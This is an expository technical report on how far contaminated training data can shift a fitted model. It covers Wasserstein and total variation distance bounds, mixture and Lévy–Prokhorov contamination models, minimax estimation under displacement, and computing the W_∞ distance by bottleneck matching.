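# Robustness of learned models to contaminated training data: Wasserstein distance bounds and mixture contamination models

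## What it means to bound the effect of contaminated training data

Faults in training data affect the model fitted to them. Sensors drift, annotators mislabel examples, and attackers add records to cause wrong predictions. Research on *robustness to contaminated training data* studies whether a limited fault in the data can cause only a limited change in the fitted model. A robustness bound is a theorem that quantifies this relationship. Given a limit on how far the training data may be from the uncontaminated data, it gives the maximum amount the model's predictions can have changed.

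Such a bound covers every fault within the assumed limit on contamination, including the one an adversary would pick, and using it doesn't require knowing which records are wrong. Because it covers the worst case, it can overstate the effect of less harmful faults. A valid bound is *vacuous* if it exceeds any change that could occur.

### The model as a function of a distribution

The theory starts by treating a dataset as a distribution instead of a list of records. Write P for the clean distribution, the one the training data would have had without contamination, and P̃ for the observed distribution, the one they actually come from. A common way to train is to choose the parameters θ with the smallest average loss:

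θ(P) = the θ that minimises E_P[ℓ(Z; θ)]

Here Z = (x, y) is an input with its label, and ℓ(Z; θ) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) defines supervised learning this way. The same formula covers training on a finite sample if P is replaced by the "empirical distribution", which puts mass 1/n on each of the n records. *Qualitative Robustness of Support Vector Machines* (Hable and Christmann, 2009) uses this approach for support vector machines, a family of regularised predictors. A single map S takes any distribution to a fitted function, and training on n records means applying S to their empirical distribution.

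The question about contamination is now whether θ is continuous, meaning that θ(P̃) is near θ(P) whenever P̃ is near P. This can fail. The sample mean minimises average squared loss, and moving a millionth of the mass far enough away can shift the mean by any amount. Hable and Christmann prove continuity for support vector machines, provided that the loss is convex with a bounded slope in the prediction and that the kernel (the function that measures similarity between inputs) is bounded and continuous. They interpret this to mean that the fitted model tolerates "small errors in many observations" and large errors in a small fraction of them. From here on, we consider these two kinds of contamination. *Displacement* may move every training point, but none farther than some radius w. *Replacement* changes a fraction ε of the points by any amount.

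Their theorem excludes squared loss, which typically conflicts with robustness when the data are unbounded. It also requires a fixed regularisation strength. If the strength shrinks to zero as the sample grows, robustness fails under very mild conditions, yet every proof known to Hable and Christmann that these machines eventually learn the best possible predictor relies on shrinking it. Continuity alone guarantees that small contamination has a small effect, but it doesn't quantify that effect, as anyone who has to approve a model would want.

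### Contamination before training, shift after it

Data can go wrong at more than one stage. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) describes a sequence: contamination turns the clean distribution into the training distribution, sampling turns that into a finite dataset, and a further shift may make the data met in use differ from all of these. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the moment of decision to separate contamination, which occurs before the model exists, from overfitting and distributional shift, which cause harm once the model is in use.

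A sensible learner acts differently depending on whether the data distribution changes before or after it chooses a model. To prepare for a future shift, distributionally robust optimisation takes a pessimistic approach and minimises the worst expected loss over a set of distributions near the data, which is a min–max problem. When the training data are already contaminated, the learner can be cautiously optimistic and search for a plausible clean distribution behind them, which Blanchet and colleagues write as a min–min problem.

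A method designed for outliers at test time can backfire when the outliers are errors in the training set. Li and colleagues examine an earlier method that allows for outliers inside the set of possible test distributions. As the permitted shift goes to zero, its objective approaches a variant of conditional value at risk, roughly an average over the 1−ε fraction of records with the largest losses. The learner therefore discards the records it fits best and keeps the outliers. That may be reasonable if the outliers will appear at test time, but if they are errors, the learner should discard them instead.

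*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks partly by the stage of the model's life at which they occur, according to the OECD's summary. It lists poisoning (tampering with training data) separately from evasion (tampering with the inputs of a finished model). The same mathematics applies to both, so it is easy to mistake a theorem about one for a theorem about the other. Much of the literature on the distance W_∞, defined below, concerns evasion. In this report, the training distribution moves from P to P̃ and the test points come from P, except where a source deals with deployment.

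### Four distances

To say that P̃ is near P one needs a distance, and all the distances used here come from one construction. A *coupling* of P and P̃ is a joint distribution π of pairs (Z, Z̃) in which Z follows P and Z̃ follows P̃. It amounts to a transport plan, a schedule of how much mass goes from each place to each other place. Two distributions usually have many couplings. Each distance below takes the best one by its own standard, with d(Z, Z̃) for the length of a move:

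- W_1(P, P̃) = min over π of E_π[d(Z, Z̃)], the smallest average move.
- W_p(P, P̃) = (min over π of E_π[d(Z, Z̃)^p])^(1/p), which weights long moves more heavily as p grows.
- W_∞(P, P̃) = min over π of the longest move in π.
- TV(P, P̃) = min over π of Pr_π(Z ≠ Z̃), the smallest share of mass that has to move at all.

The first three are Wasserstein distances and the last is total variation. Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, define W_∞ on finite sets in this way and note that it is the limit of W_p as p grows. For continuous distributions, the "longest move" becomes an essential supremum, which ignores sets of pairs with probability zero; the review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives that version. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) gives a form without couplings, in which W_∞ is the smallest δ such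 that no region has more mass under one distribution than its enlargement by δ has under the other. Total variation also equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to the same event. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* notes that some authors define it as twice this value, so constants from different papers may differ by a factor of two.

On the real line, the best coupling comes from sorting both sets of points and pairing the smallest with the smallest, the next with the next, and so on. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) proves that this pairing attains W_1, which is then the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. W_∞ is the largest gap between the quantile functions, as *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) records. Suppose the clean distribution puts a quarter of its mass on each of 0, 1,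 2 and 3.

| Observed points | What happened | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 1.2, 2.2, 3.2 | every point moved by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 2, 11 | the 3 became 11 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | the 0 became 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The uniform nudge has the maximum total variation, since no point stayed exactly where it was, but its W_∞ is small. For the stray 11, total variation is small and W_∞ is large. In that row W_p = 8·(1/4)^(1/p), which climbs from 2 at p = 1 to about 7 at p = 10 and towards 8 as p grows. If no record moved farther than w, then W_∞ is at most w, but the converse is false. In the last row, one record moved by 4, yet W_∞ is 1, because shifting all four points by 1 produces the same observed set.

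These disagreements persist as contamination shrinks. If a fraction 1/n of the mass moves by 8, W_1 is 8/n, which goes to zero as n grows, while W_∞ stays at 8. *Stability of invariant measures* (2008) proves more generally that W_∞ is not equivalent to W_p for any finite p. W_1 can also go to zero while total variation stays fixed. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) uses the density 1 + sin(2πnx) on the interval from 0 to 1. Its W_1 distance from the uniform distribution is 1/(2πn), but its total variation distance is 1/π, about 0.32, for every n.

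### A constant times a distance

Most of the guarantees have one shape:

change in prediction ≤ K · D(P, P̃)

D is one of the distances and K is the *stability constant*, which depends on the learning method and on assumptions about the data. A short argument with couplings gives the product. Let g be any function of a data point that changes by at most L per unit of distance (an L-Lipschitz function). For every coupling, the averages of g under P and P̃ differ by at most E_π|g(Z) − g(Z̃)|, which is at most L·E_π[d(Z, Z̃)]. Choosing the best coupling gives L·W_1, so bounding the slope of g limits the effect of moving data points. Because W_1 ≤ W_p ≤ W_∞, the same bound holds with the larger distances. If instead |g| is at most B, only pairs with Z ≠ Z̃ contribute, each by at most 2B. The averages then differ by at most 2B·TV, which limits the effect of replacing data points, however far the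 replacements are from the originals.

For training, the natural g is the gradient of the loss, since the average gradient is zero at the minimiser. *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), on choosing training examples for language models, assumes that this gradient is Lipschitz in the data point for its own Wasserstein stability bound. The curvature of the loss determines how far the minimiser moves when the average gradient changes, and the bounds for regularised learners depend on this curvature.

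Squared loss is one reason to use W_∞ even when a bound in W_1 is sharper. A W_1 ball of radius ρ allows a fraction δ of the mass to move a distance ρ/δ. This raises the average squared loss by roughly δ·(ρ/δ)² = ρ²/δ, which grows without bound as δ shrinks. Li and colleagues state the general result that a loss that grows faster than linearly has an infinite worst-case average over a W_1 ball of any positive radius. Inside a W_∞ ball, no mass can move farther than the radius, so the worst-case average loss equals the average of the worst losses near each point, an identity that *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification* (2022) develops. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes W_∞ as less convenient to compute but natural when every sample must stay within a prescribed radius.

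### What the guarantee protects

"The effect" of contamination can mean the change in a single prediction, the error on clean data, or the reliability of a stated margin of error.

A person refused a loan cares about how much contamination changed their own prediction, which is the difference between the outputs of θ(P̃) and θ(P) at their input x. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) derives guarantees about a model's behaviour from bounds on its parameters. It computes an interval containing every parameter value that training could reach under a given attack, then works out the worst the model could do with parameters in that interval.

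Whoever runs the model may care more about its average loss on clean data, E_P[ℓ(Z; θ(P̃))]. *Regularization Helps with Mitigating Poisoning Attacks* (2020) bounds this loss for mixture contamination, P̃ = (1−ε)P + εQ with an arbitrary contaminant Q. It first bounds the Wasserstein distance from P̃ to P by ε times the distance from Q to P, so a rare contaminant can still do harm if it is far from P. Some error bounds are not proportional to the distance. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) bounds the excess error of a model fitted to a substitute distribution by a constant times the square root of a sum. One term is a Lipschitz constant times the W_1 distance between the two input distributions, and the others remain even when that distance is zero. Because of the square root, cutting the distance a hundredfold shrinks its contribution to the bound only tenfold.

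A bound on the prediction at every input also bounds the average error, as long as the loss is not too steep. The converse does not hold, because P may put almost no mass near the input of interest.

The last target is *coverage*, the probability that a prediction interval contains the true label. Conformal prediction, the usual method, scores the model's errors on held-out records and sets the interval's width from a quantile of those scores, so contaminated held-out records give the wrong width. *When Environments Shift* (2026), which deals with changes at deployment, shows that a Wasserstein error ε_W in the data causes an error of at most ε_W/σ_min in the distribution of scores, where σ_min is the smallest scale by which the method divides them. This bound alone does not limit the loss of coverage, which also depends on how many scores lie close to the cutoff, because a small change in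 a score there can move a label from inside the interval to outside it. Total variation is easier to use here because it limits the change in the probability of any event. If 1% of the mass is replaced, the coverage of an interval fixed in advance falls by at most one percentage point. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) separates coverage from the stability of the estimated set itself, and studies the latter for any contaminant with less than half the mass.

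### A running example

One small problem will serve to test the bounds. The input x is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is y = 0.8x. The learner is ridge regression through the origin. It predicts θx and picks the θ that minimises the average of

½(y − θx)² + ½·0.5·θ²

where the second term penalises steep slopes. Setting the derivative to zero gives E[xy] = (E[x²] + 0.5)·θ, which on clean data reads 0.8 = 1.5θ. The clean slope is 0.8/1.5 = 0.533.

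The penalty alone causes the gap between 0.533 and the true 0.8, so a guarantee on predictions compares the contaminated slope with 0.533. At x = 1 the clean prediction is 0.533, the average of ½(y − θx)² on clean data is about 0.036, and an interval extending 0.267 on either side of the prediction is just wide enough to cover every clean label. Even in this example, contamination can affect these targets differently. Contamination that steepens the slope slightly changes every prediction but lowers the error on clean data, because it undoes some of the shrinkage.

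Two examples of contamination will recur. In the first, every label shifts by 0.1 in whichever direction does the most harm. The W_∞ distance between the clean and contaminated distributions is 0.1, and the total variation distance is 1. In the second, 1% of the labels shift by 50, up at x = 1 and down at x = −1, and the rest are unchanged. The total variation distance is 0.01 and the W_∞ distance is 50, more than sixty times the size of any clean label. The continuity theorem of Hable and Christmann does not apply because the loss is squared and the labels have no upper limit.

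## Choosing a contamination model

A contamination model is the set of observed distributions P̃ that a guarantee must cover for a given clean distribution P. The guarantee does not apply if this set omits the fault that occurred, and the bound may be vacuous if the set includes many faults that never occur. The right choice depends mainly on whether the fault replaced some records or shifted all of them.

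### Models that replace records

In Peter Huber's 1964 mixture model, P̃ = (1−ε)P + εQ, each record comes from an arbitrary distribution Q with probability ε. According to Blanchet and colleagues, Huber assumed in his paper that P was normal and ε was a known constant. The model fits bulk scraping when junk pages make up a fixed share of the dataset, regardless of what the good pages contain.

A mixture adds mass but cannot delete particular records, because P̃ keeps at least a fraction 1−ε of P's mass everywhere. In the earlier four-point example where the 3 became 11, the observed distribution has no mass at 3, so no mixture with ε below 1 produces it. The *total variation neighbourhood*, which contains every P̃ with TV(P, P̃) ≤ ε, does include it. An adversary in this model may move any fraction ε of the mass anywhere, so the neighbourhood contains all of Huber's mixtures with the same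 ε. Suppose a scraper fails on one file format and stores an error page in place of each failed document. This deletes particular documents, so the total variation neighbourhood fits and the mixture is too narrow.

The *adaptive adversary* inspects n clean records after sampling and replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary points, so the total variation distance between the clean and contaminated empirical distributions is at most ε. This model fits an attacker who can read and edit the stored dataset. Huber's model is a closer fit for an attacker who can only publish web pages and hope that a crawler collects them.

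In a sample of 1,000 records with ε = 0.01, the adaptive adversary can change at most 10. A 1% mixture produces 10 bad records on average, but more than 10 in about 40% of samples. Applying a theorem about the adaptive adversary to data from a mixture therefore requires setting ε somewhat above the mixture's contamination fraction.

### Models that move records

*W_1 contamination* limits the average displacement by requiring W_1(P, P̃) ≤ ρ. Blanchet and colleagues mention it as a model of rounding errors. It is most useful when the average size of the error is known but there is no maximum. Suppose clean readings follow a normal distribution and a sensor adds independent normal noise. The gap between the quantile functions of the clean and noisy readings grows without limit in the tails, so W_∞ is infinite, while W_1 is finite and small if the noise is small.

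The drawback of limiting the average displacement is that it allows rare, long moves. With a radius of ρ = 0.5, 1% of labels can shift by 50, or every label can shift by 0.5. Limiting the mean square displacement with W_2 restricts long moves more, but still sets no maximum distance.

*W_∞ contamination* sets that maximum by requiring W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ w. It suits rounding better than W_1 contamination does, because rounding to the nearest whole unit moves no reading by more than 0.5. But the radius w must grow with the number of measurements per record. A record with 100 rounded measurements can move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5·√100 = 5. Lossy compression has a similar limit if it rounds each stored coefficient to a multiple of a fixed step.

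Calibration differences can also move every record. Chao and Dobriban (2023), in *Statistical Estimation Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of tissue images from several hospitals, where differences in imaging technique change every image a little instead of creating outliers. They suggest a Wasserstein model for such data. W_∞ is suitable if someone can state the largest difference the equipment could cause.

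### Allowing both at once

Many datasets contain rounded measurements and a few fake records. The fake records rule out a small W_∞ radius, and the rounding rules out a small total variation distance. The Lévy–Prokhorov distance allows for both. Bennouna and Van Parys (2022), in *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions*, use a version with two limits. For a displacement radius w, it measures the smallest share of mass that has to move farther than w:

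LP_w(P, P̃) = min over π of Pr_π(d(Z, Z̃) > w)

The model requires LP_w(P, P̃) ≤ ε. Setting w = 0 gives the total variation neighbourhood, and setting ε = 0 gives W_∞ contamination.

Bennouna and Van Parys prove that this set, the distributions with LP_w below ε, contains exactly the clean distributions that could lie behind the observed one under the combined fault. In their model, each observed record is a clean record plus noise of size at most w, except that with probability below ε it is arbitrary. The size of the noise, the choice of records to corrupt and the replacements may all depend on one another and on the clean data.

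The classical Lévy–Prokhorov metric uses a single number as both the radius and the fraction. This is awkward in practice because a radius has units and a fraction does not, so recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres changes the trade-off between them. Setting separate limits on the two avoids this. *Wasserstein Filtering* (2026) also uses two parameters, a radius and a contaminated fraction of up to one half. For clean distributions with bounded covariance, and under a condition on the dimension, its estimator has a worst-case error proportional to the radius, which is the best possible rate. This result assumes that the estimator has access to the whole observed distribution, without sampling error.

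The models are partly nested. Every Huber mixture lies in the total variation neighbourhood with the same ε, and that neighbourhood lies in the Lévy–Prokhorov model for every w. The W_∞ ball of radius w lies in both the Lévy–Prokhorov model with the same w and the W_1 ball of radius w. Neither the total variation neighbourhood nor the W_∞ ball contains the other. A W_1 ball of radius ρ lies in the Lévy–Prokhorov model with fraction ρ/w, since at most that share of the mass can move farther than w when the average distance moved is at most ρ. A later section splits the mass in this way to combine guarantees.

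### How a mixture looks to each distance

To apply a theorem stated for a Wasserstein distance to a suspected mixture, one needs to know how far P̃ is from P. For total variation, the difference between P and P̃ on any event is ε times the difference between P and Q, so TV(P, P̃) = ε·TV(P, Q), which is at most ε for any Q.

The same argument works for W_1. By a result called Kantorovich duality, W_1 equals the largest difference in average that any function g with slope at most 1 can have under the two distributions. For a mixture,

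E_P[g] − E_P̃[g] = ε·(E_P[g] − E_Q[g])

for every such g. Taking the largest value on both sides gives

W_1(P, P̃) = ε·W_1(P, Q).

This is an equality, so no choice of coupling can reduce it. If P has a finite mean but Q does not, as when Q is the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution, then W_1(P, P̃) is infinite for every positive ε.

For larger p, a coupling gives an upper bound. Leave a record where it is with probability 1−ε, and with probability ε move it according to the best coupling of P and Q. The average p-th power of the move is ε·W_p(P, Q)^p, so

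W_p(P, P̃) ≤ ε^(1/p)·W_p(P, Q).

As p grows, ε^(1/p) approaches 1, so a small contaminated fraction lowers the bound less and less. At ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.01 for p = 1, 0.1 for p = 2 and 0.63 for p = 10. The second running example, in which 1% of the labels shift by 50, attains the bound at every p, with W_1 = 0.5, W_2 = 5 and W_∞ = 50.

W_∞ also has a lower bound that does not depend on ε. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of places where it has mass. If Q has mass near a point q, that mass must have come from somewhere in P's support. Therefore

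W_∞(P, P̃) ≥ the largest distance from a point of Q's support to P's support,

however small ε is, as long as it is positive.

When Q's support lies inside P's, this lower bound is zero, and the true distance depends on the shape of P. Two cases show how much it can vary. In the first, P puts half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and contamination moves mass ε from 0 to 1. The observed distribution then has mass ½ + ε at 1, where P has only ½. The extra mass must come from 0, so W_∞ = 1.

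In the second case, P is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and P̃ = (1−ε)P + εQ with all of Q's mass at 1. As before, the best coupling pairs equal quantiles. At level u, the clean quantile is u, and the observed quantile is u/(1−ε) for u below 1−ε and 1 otherwise. The gap between them grows from 0 to ε as u rises to 1−ε, then shrinks back to 0 as u rises to 1. W_∞ is the largest gap, ε.

| Case, with ε = 0.01 | TV | W_1 | W_2 | W_∞ |
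|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mass moved from 0 to 1, no mass between | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1% of the mass added at 1, the rest uniform on [0, 1] | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.0058 | 0.01 |

The difference comes from the mass between 0 and 1. On the interval, points just below 1 can supply the surplus at 1, points slightly lower can replace those, and so on down to 0, so every point moves only a little. When all the mass is at 0 and 1, some of it must move the full distance from 0 to 1. The small moves on the interval also explain why W_2 in the second row is ten times smaller than the general upper bound of 0.058.

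Suppose a gap of width g divides the clean data into two clusters, and contamination changes the share of records in each cluster without putting any records in the gap. Then the W_∞ distance between the clean and contaminated data is at least g, however small the change in shares. Class labels create such a gap if the distance between records counts a difference in label as at least g. Any change in the class proportions then makes W_∞ at least g.

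Connected support helps keep W_∞ small only if P has enough mass between the points removed and the points added. On an interval where P's density is at least c, replacing a fraction ε by other points of the interval gives W_∞ of at most ε/c, so a thinly populated stretch can make the distance large. High dimension can also make it large. Suppose P is uniform on a ten-dimensional cube with side length 1, and contamination adds mass ε at the centre. That mass has to come from a surrounding ball whose clean mass is at least ε. A ball of radius r in ten dimensions has volume about 2.55·r^10, so r must be at least (ε/2.55)^(1/10). For ε = 0.01 this is 0.57, and for one record in a million it is still 0.23. In high-dimensional data, W_∞ can therefore be large even when the contaminated fraction is small and the clean data have no gaps.

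### Why averaging can work under displacement

The choice of contamination model also affects which learner to use. Statisticians compare a learner's worst-case expected error with the *minimax risk*, the smallest worst-case expected error that any estimator can achieve over a given contamination model. Under Huber's model, the sample mean has unbounded worst-case error for any positive ε, so estimating well requires a robust estimator such as the median. A later section covers the robust alternatives.

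Under Wasserstein contamination the sample mean can be the best possible choice. Chao and Dobriban study W_2 contamination of radius ρ for data with m coordinates, where the average variance per coordinate is at most σ². On n clean records the sample mean has a squared error of up to mσ²/n. They compute the minimax risk for several adversaries and find that the sample mean attains it exactly, at every ρ:

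- If the adversary shifts all records by the same vector, the risk is ρ² + mσ²/n.
- If it can coordinate the changes across the sample, the risk is (ρ + σ√(m/n))².

With one coordinate, σ = 1, n = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the clean risk is 0.01. The constant shift raises it to 0.02, and the coordinated attack raises it to 0.04. The coordinated attack pushes every record in the direction in which the sample average already deviates from the true mean. Seeing the sample at most doubles the risk compared with the constant shift. More data do not remove the ρ² term, because a constant shift of every record looks the same as a different true mean.

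These results carry over to W_∞ almost unchanged. W_∞ contamination allows a constant shift of length w, so no estimator can have a worst-case risk below w² + mσ²/n. Every W_∞ ball lies inside the W_2 ball of the same radius, so the sample mean's risk is at most (w + σ√(m/n))². This upper bound is at most twice the lower bound, so the sample mean's worst-case risk is within a factor of two of the best possible.

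Chao and Dobriban study linear regression when the inputs are fixed and contamination moves only the labels. They show that ordinary least squares is exactly minimax for prediction error at the training inputs, and that its squared error for the coefficients is within a factor of four of the optimum.

The best estimator on clean data may not be the best on contaminated data. If the data are uniform on an interval of length 1 with unknown centre, the best estimator on clean data is the midpoint between the smallest and largest observations. At n = 100 its squared error is about 0.00005, against 0.0008 for the sample mean. But the midpoint depends entirely on two records, while each record has only a small influence on the mean, which makes the mean more robust to displacement. Chao and Dobriban recommend switching to the mean once ρ exceeds roughly 1/n.

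Estimating a whole density is harder than estimating a mean. The usual method, kernel smoothing, estimates the density at a point by a weighted count of nearby records. Dobriban (2025), in *Solving a Research Problem in Mathematical Statistics with AI Assistance*, reports the optimal rate under W_p contamination for finite p, which he derived with substantial help from GPT-5 Pro. If the density has smoothness s (roughly, the number of derivatives it has), the minimax squared error at a point is of the order of the larger of

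n^(−2s/(2s+m)) and ρ^(2s/(s+1+m/p)).

Kernel smoothing attains this rate if it averages over a wider neighbourhood when ρ is large. With s = 2 and W_2 contamination, the error from contamination shrinks like ρ^1.14 in one dimension but only like ρ^0.5 in ten dimensions, so ordinary methods can be optimal even when the best achievable error is large.

The evidence for classical methods is weaker under W_1. Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, show that the minimax error for the mean of a normal distribution with identity covariance is of order max(√(m/n), ρ), and that the same rate holds for a covariance matrix. They attain this rate with a generative adversarial network, which fits a normal distribution by making its samples hard for a second network to distinguish from the observed data. They restrict the second network to a small class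 of functions because the full W_1 distance between a sample and the distribution it came from can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/m). Their theorem assumes that training finds the best fit, and they acknowledge that no theory guarantees this.

A W_1 limit of ρ keeps the population mean within ρ of its clean value, but the sample mean can still fluctuate widely around the population mean. This is because a W_1 ball of any positive radius contains distributions with infinite variance, as the mixture formula shows. A W_2 limit excludes such distributions whenever the clean variance is finite.

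Liu and Loh's simulations show when the network is worth using instead of the sample mean. They contaminate 10% of normal data with draws from one of three distributions. When the contaminant is a Cauchy distribution, the network does far better. With 20 coordinates and 100 records, its squared error is 0.37, while the sample mean's is more than 16,000. But their theorem does not cover this case, because W_1 is infinite for the mixture. When the contaminant is a Gumbel distribution, which is skewed but has finite variance, the sample mean has the lower error in 14 of the 16 combinations of dimension and sample size, although Liu and Loh describe the network as consistently better.

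Their regression result also needs caution because it appears too pessimistic. They state that no estimator of the coefficients can have a worst-case error below the order of √ρ, which is much larger than ρ when ρ is small. But if inputs and noise are normal and the coefficients are bounded, two regression models whose coefficients differ by δ are at least a constant times δ apart in W_1. Choosing the model closest to the observed distribution therefore gives an error of order ρ once the sample is large enough. Chao and Dobriban's error for displaced labels is likewise proportional to the displacement.

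### A table for choosing

If contamination displaces records, it is therefore reasonable to keep an ordinary learner and bound how much its predictions change. If contamination replaces records, the learner itself usually has to limit each record's influence. The table pairs what is known about a fault with a contamination model. In the running example, shifting every label by 0.1 belongs in the W_∞ row, and shifting 1% of labels by 50 belongs in the Huber row.

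| What is known about the fault | Model | Limits to supply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk enters at a fixed rate, whatever the good records contain | Huber's mixture | ε | Cannot represent the loss of particular records |
| Some records disappear or change, depending on their content | Total variation neighbourhood | ε | Counts even a tiny change as a full replacement |
| An attacker can read and edit the stored dataset | Adaptive adversary | Largest number of edits, εn | Excludes small errors in the remaining records |
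| Errors have a known average size but no maximum | W_1, or W_2 if the mean square is known | ρ | Allows a few records to move very far |
| Rounding, compression or calibration errors have a known maximum | W_∞ | w | One distant stray record makes the radius large |
| Most records have bounded errors and a few may be arbitrary | Lévy–Prokhorov | w and ε | Needs two limits, and a guarantee that handles both |

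## Estimating the Wasserstein-infinity distance

The W_∞ contamination model requires a radius w, but the clean data needed to calculate it are usually missing. The radius can instead come from knowledge of the process that altered the data, a trusted clean sample, or an assumption. The strength of the final guarantee depends on which of these sources is used.

### Where the radius comes from

Knowing how the data was altered supports the strongest claim about W_∞. If a database rounds every measurement to the nearest multiple of h, the earlier rounding argument shows that W_∞ is at most (h/2)·√m for records with m measurements, even if the original records are unavailable. The bound has no sampling error because the argument pairs each record in the finite dataset with its own rounded version.

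This argument requires a true maximum error. If a manufacturer's stated tolerance covers only 95% of readings, it does not bound the error in the other 5%, and the Lévy–Prokhorov model fits better. Compression can cause the same problem if the encoder doesn't enforce a maximum error. Compressing 1,000 retained originals and recording the largest error shows only, with 95% confidence, that at most 0.3% of files have a larger one.

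A trusted reference sample might come from a recently calibrated instrument or from hand-checked records. Its records need not correspond to the observed ones. Liu, Liu and Lu (2018), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance*, list the triangle inequality among the properties of W_∞. It gives

W_∞(P, P̃) ≤ W_∞(P, P_n) + W_∞(P_n, P̃_n) + W_∞(P̃_n, P̃)

where P_n and P̃_n are the empirical distributions of the reference and observed samples. The data determine only the middle term. The other two are sampling errors, and bounding them takes a theorem with assumptions about P and P̃. The resulting claim holds with a stated probability. The same inequality, rearranged, gives a lower bound on W_∞(P, P̃), so a reference sample can also refute a radius that is too small.

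Without either source, an analyst can only assume a budget w and conclude that if no record moved farther than w, the prediction changed by at most K·w. It is often more useful to start with the largest acceptable change and solve for w. If K = 2 and that change is 0.1, the guarantee holds up to w = 0.05, and someone who knows the data source can judge whether larger errors are plausible.

### Computing the distance between two samples

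For two samples of n records each, W_∞ is the length of the longest pair in the one-to-one pairing that makes this length as small as possible. Computer scientists call this pairing a *bottleneck matching*. Its longest pair has to equal one of the n² distances between a clean record and an observed one, which makes a search possible. Kerber, Morozov and Nigmetov (2016), in *Geometry Helps to Compare Persistence Diagrams*, describe the method:

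1. Compute all n² distances and sort them.
2. Take the middle value as a threshold r.
3. Connect every clean record to every observed record within distance r.
4. Test whether these connections allow a perfect matching, which pairs every record with exactly one partner.
5. If they do, discard all values above r. If not, discard r and all values below it. Return to step 2 until one value remains.

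The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm carries out the test in step 4. It builds a matching by finding *augmenting paths*, which start at an unmatched clean record, end at an unmatched observed record, and alternate between connections outside and inside the matching. Swapping the two kinds of connection along a path adds one pair to the matching. When no augmenting path remains, the matching is as large as possible, and it is perfect if it has n pairs.

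If the clean sample is {0, 1, 2} and the observed sample is {0.1, 1.1, 2.1}, the smallest of the nine pairwise distances is 0.1. A threshold of 0.1 is enough to match each clean point to its shifted copy, so W_∞ = 0.1.

If the observed sample is instead {0.1, 1.1, 9}, the distances take the values 0.1, 0.9, 1.1, 1.9, 7, 8 and 9. The search starts at 1.9 and fails because 9 is farther than that from 0, 1 and 2. At 8 it succeeds by pairing 0 with 0.1, 1 with 1.1, and 2 with 9. The same pairing works at 7, so W_∞ = 7.

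A failed test also shows how much of the mass must move farther than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, the largest matching in this example contains only two of the three pairs, so a third of the mass must move farther than 0.1. This share is the Lévy–Prokhorov distance LP_w at w = 0.1. *Bottleneck Profiles and Discrete Prokhorov Metrics for Persistence Diagrams* (2021) uses Hopcroft–Karp to compute such values at different thresholds. If the unmatched share falls to 1% at a small threshold and stays there until the threshold is much larger, the data probably contain a few stray records among many slightly displaced ones.

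The Hausdorff distance also provides a quick preliminary check. It is the largest distance from any record in either sample to the nearest record in the other. *Tensor Algebra Toolkit for Folded Mixture Models* (2025) proves that the bottleneck distance is never smaller than the Hausdorff distance, which is already 7 in the second example.

A general Hopcroft–Karp test takes on the order of n^2.5 steps, about ten billion for 10,000 records. Algorithms that use the positions of the points are faster. *Geometric Matching and Bottleneck Problems* (Cabello, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) achieves nearly linear time in any fixed dimension when distance means the largest change in any coordinate. If the samples differ in size, copying the records in each can make the sizes equal. For example, three copies of each of 100 records and two copies of each of 150 records give 300 on both sides.

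### Sampling error without gaps

Two clean samples from the same distribution also differ. García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, bound this sampling error for data with m coordinates. They assume that the data fill a bounded, connected region with a reasonably regular boundary, and that the density lies between two positive constants throughout it. Then, with probability close to 1, W_∞(P, P_n) is at most

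- C·(ln n)^(3/4)/√n for m = 2
- C·(ln n/n)^(1/m) for m ≥ 3.

These rates are the best possible. In one dimension, the error comes from too many sample points falling on one side of the region. In two dimensions, fluctuations at every scale contribute. In three or more, the error comes from local crowding and gaps among the points. The constant C depends on the region, the bounds on the density and the chosen failure probability, but the theorem gives no value for it. The theorem therefore describes how the error shrinks as n grows, but it can't be used to compute a numerical guarantee.

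In one dimension, Liu, Liu and Lu do supply a number. If the data lie between 0 and 1 with density at least λ, then with probability at least 1−δ

W_∞(P, P_n) ≤ (1/λ)·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The proof starts from a standard bound on the largest vertical gap between the cumulative distribution functions of the sample and of P. W_∞ is the largest horizontal gap between the same two curves. Since the curve for P rises with slope at least λ, the largest horizontal gap is at most the largest vertical gap divided by λ.

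For λ = 0.5, n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.086. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 74,000 records. The triangle inequality requires two such terms, one for each distribution. If both distributions meet the condition and each term is assigned half the failure probability, the terms add 0.187 to the measured distance with n = 1,000 for each. If a sensor shifts every reading by 0.1, sampling error can raise the measured distance to 0.287, and adding 0.187 to that gives a certified radius of up to 0.47.

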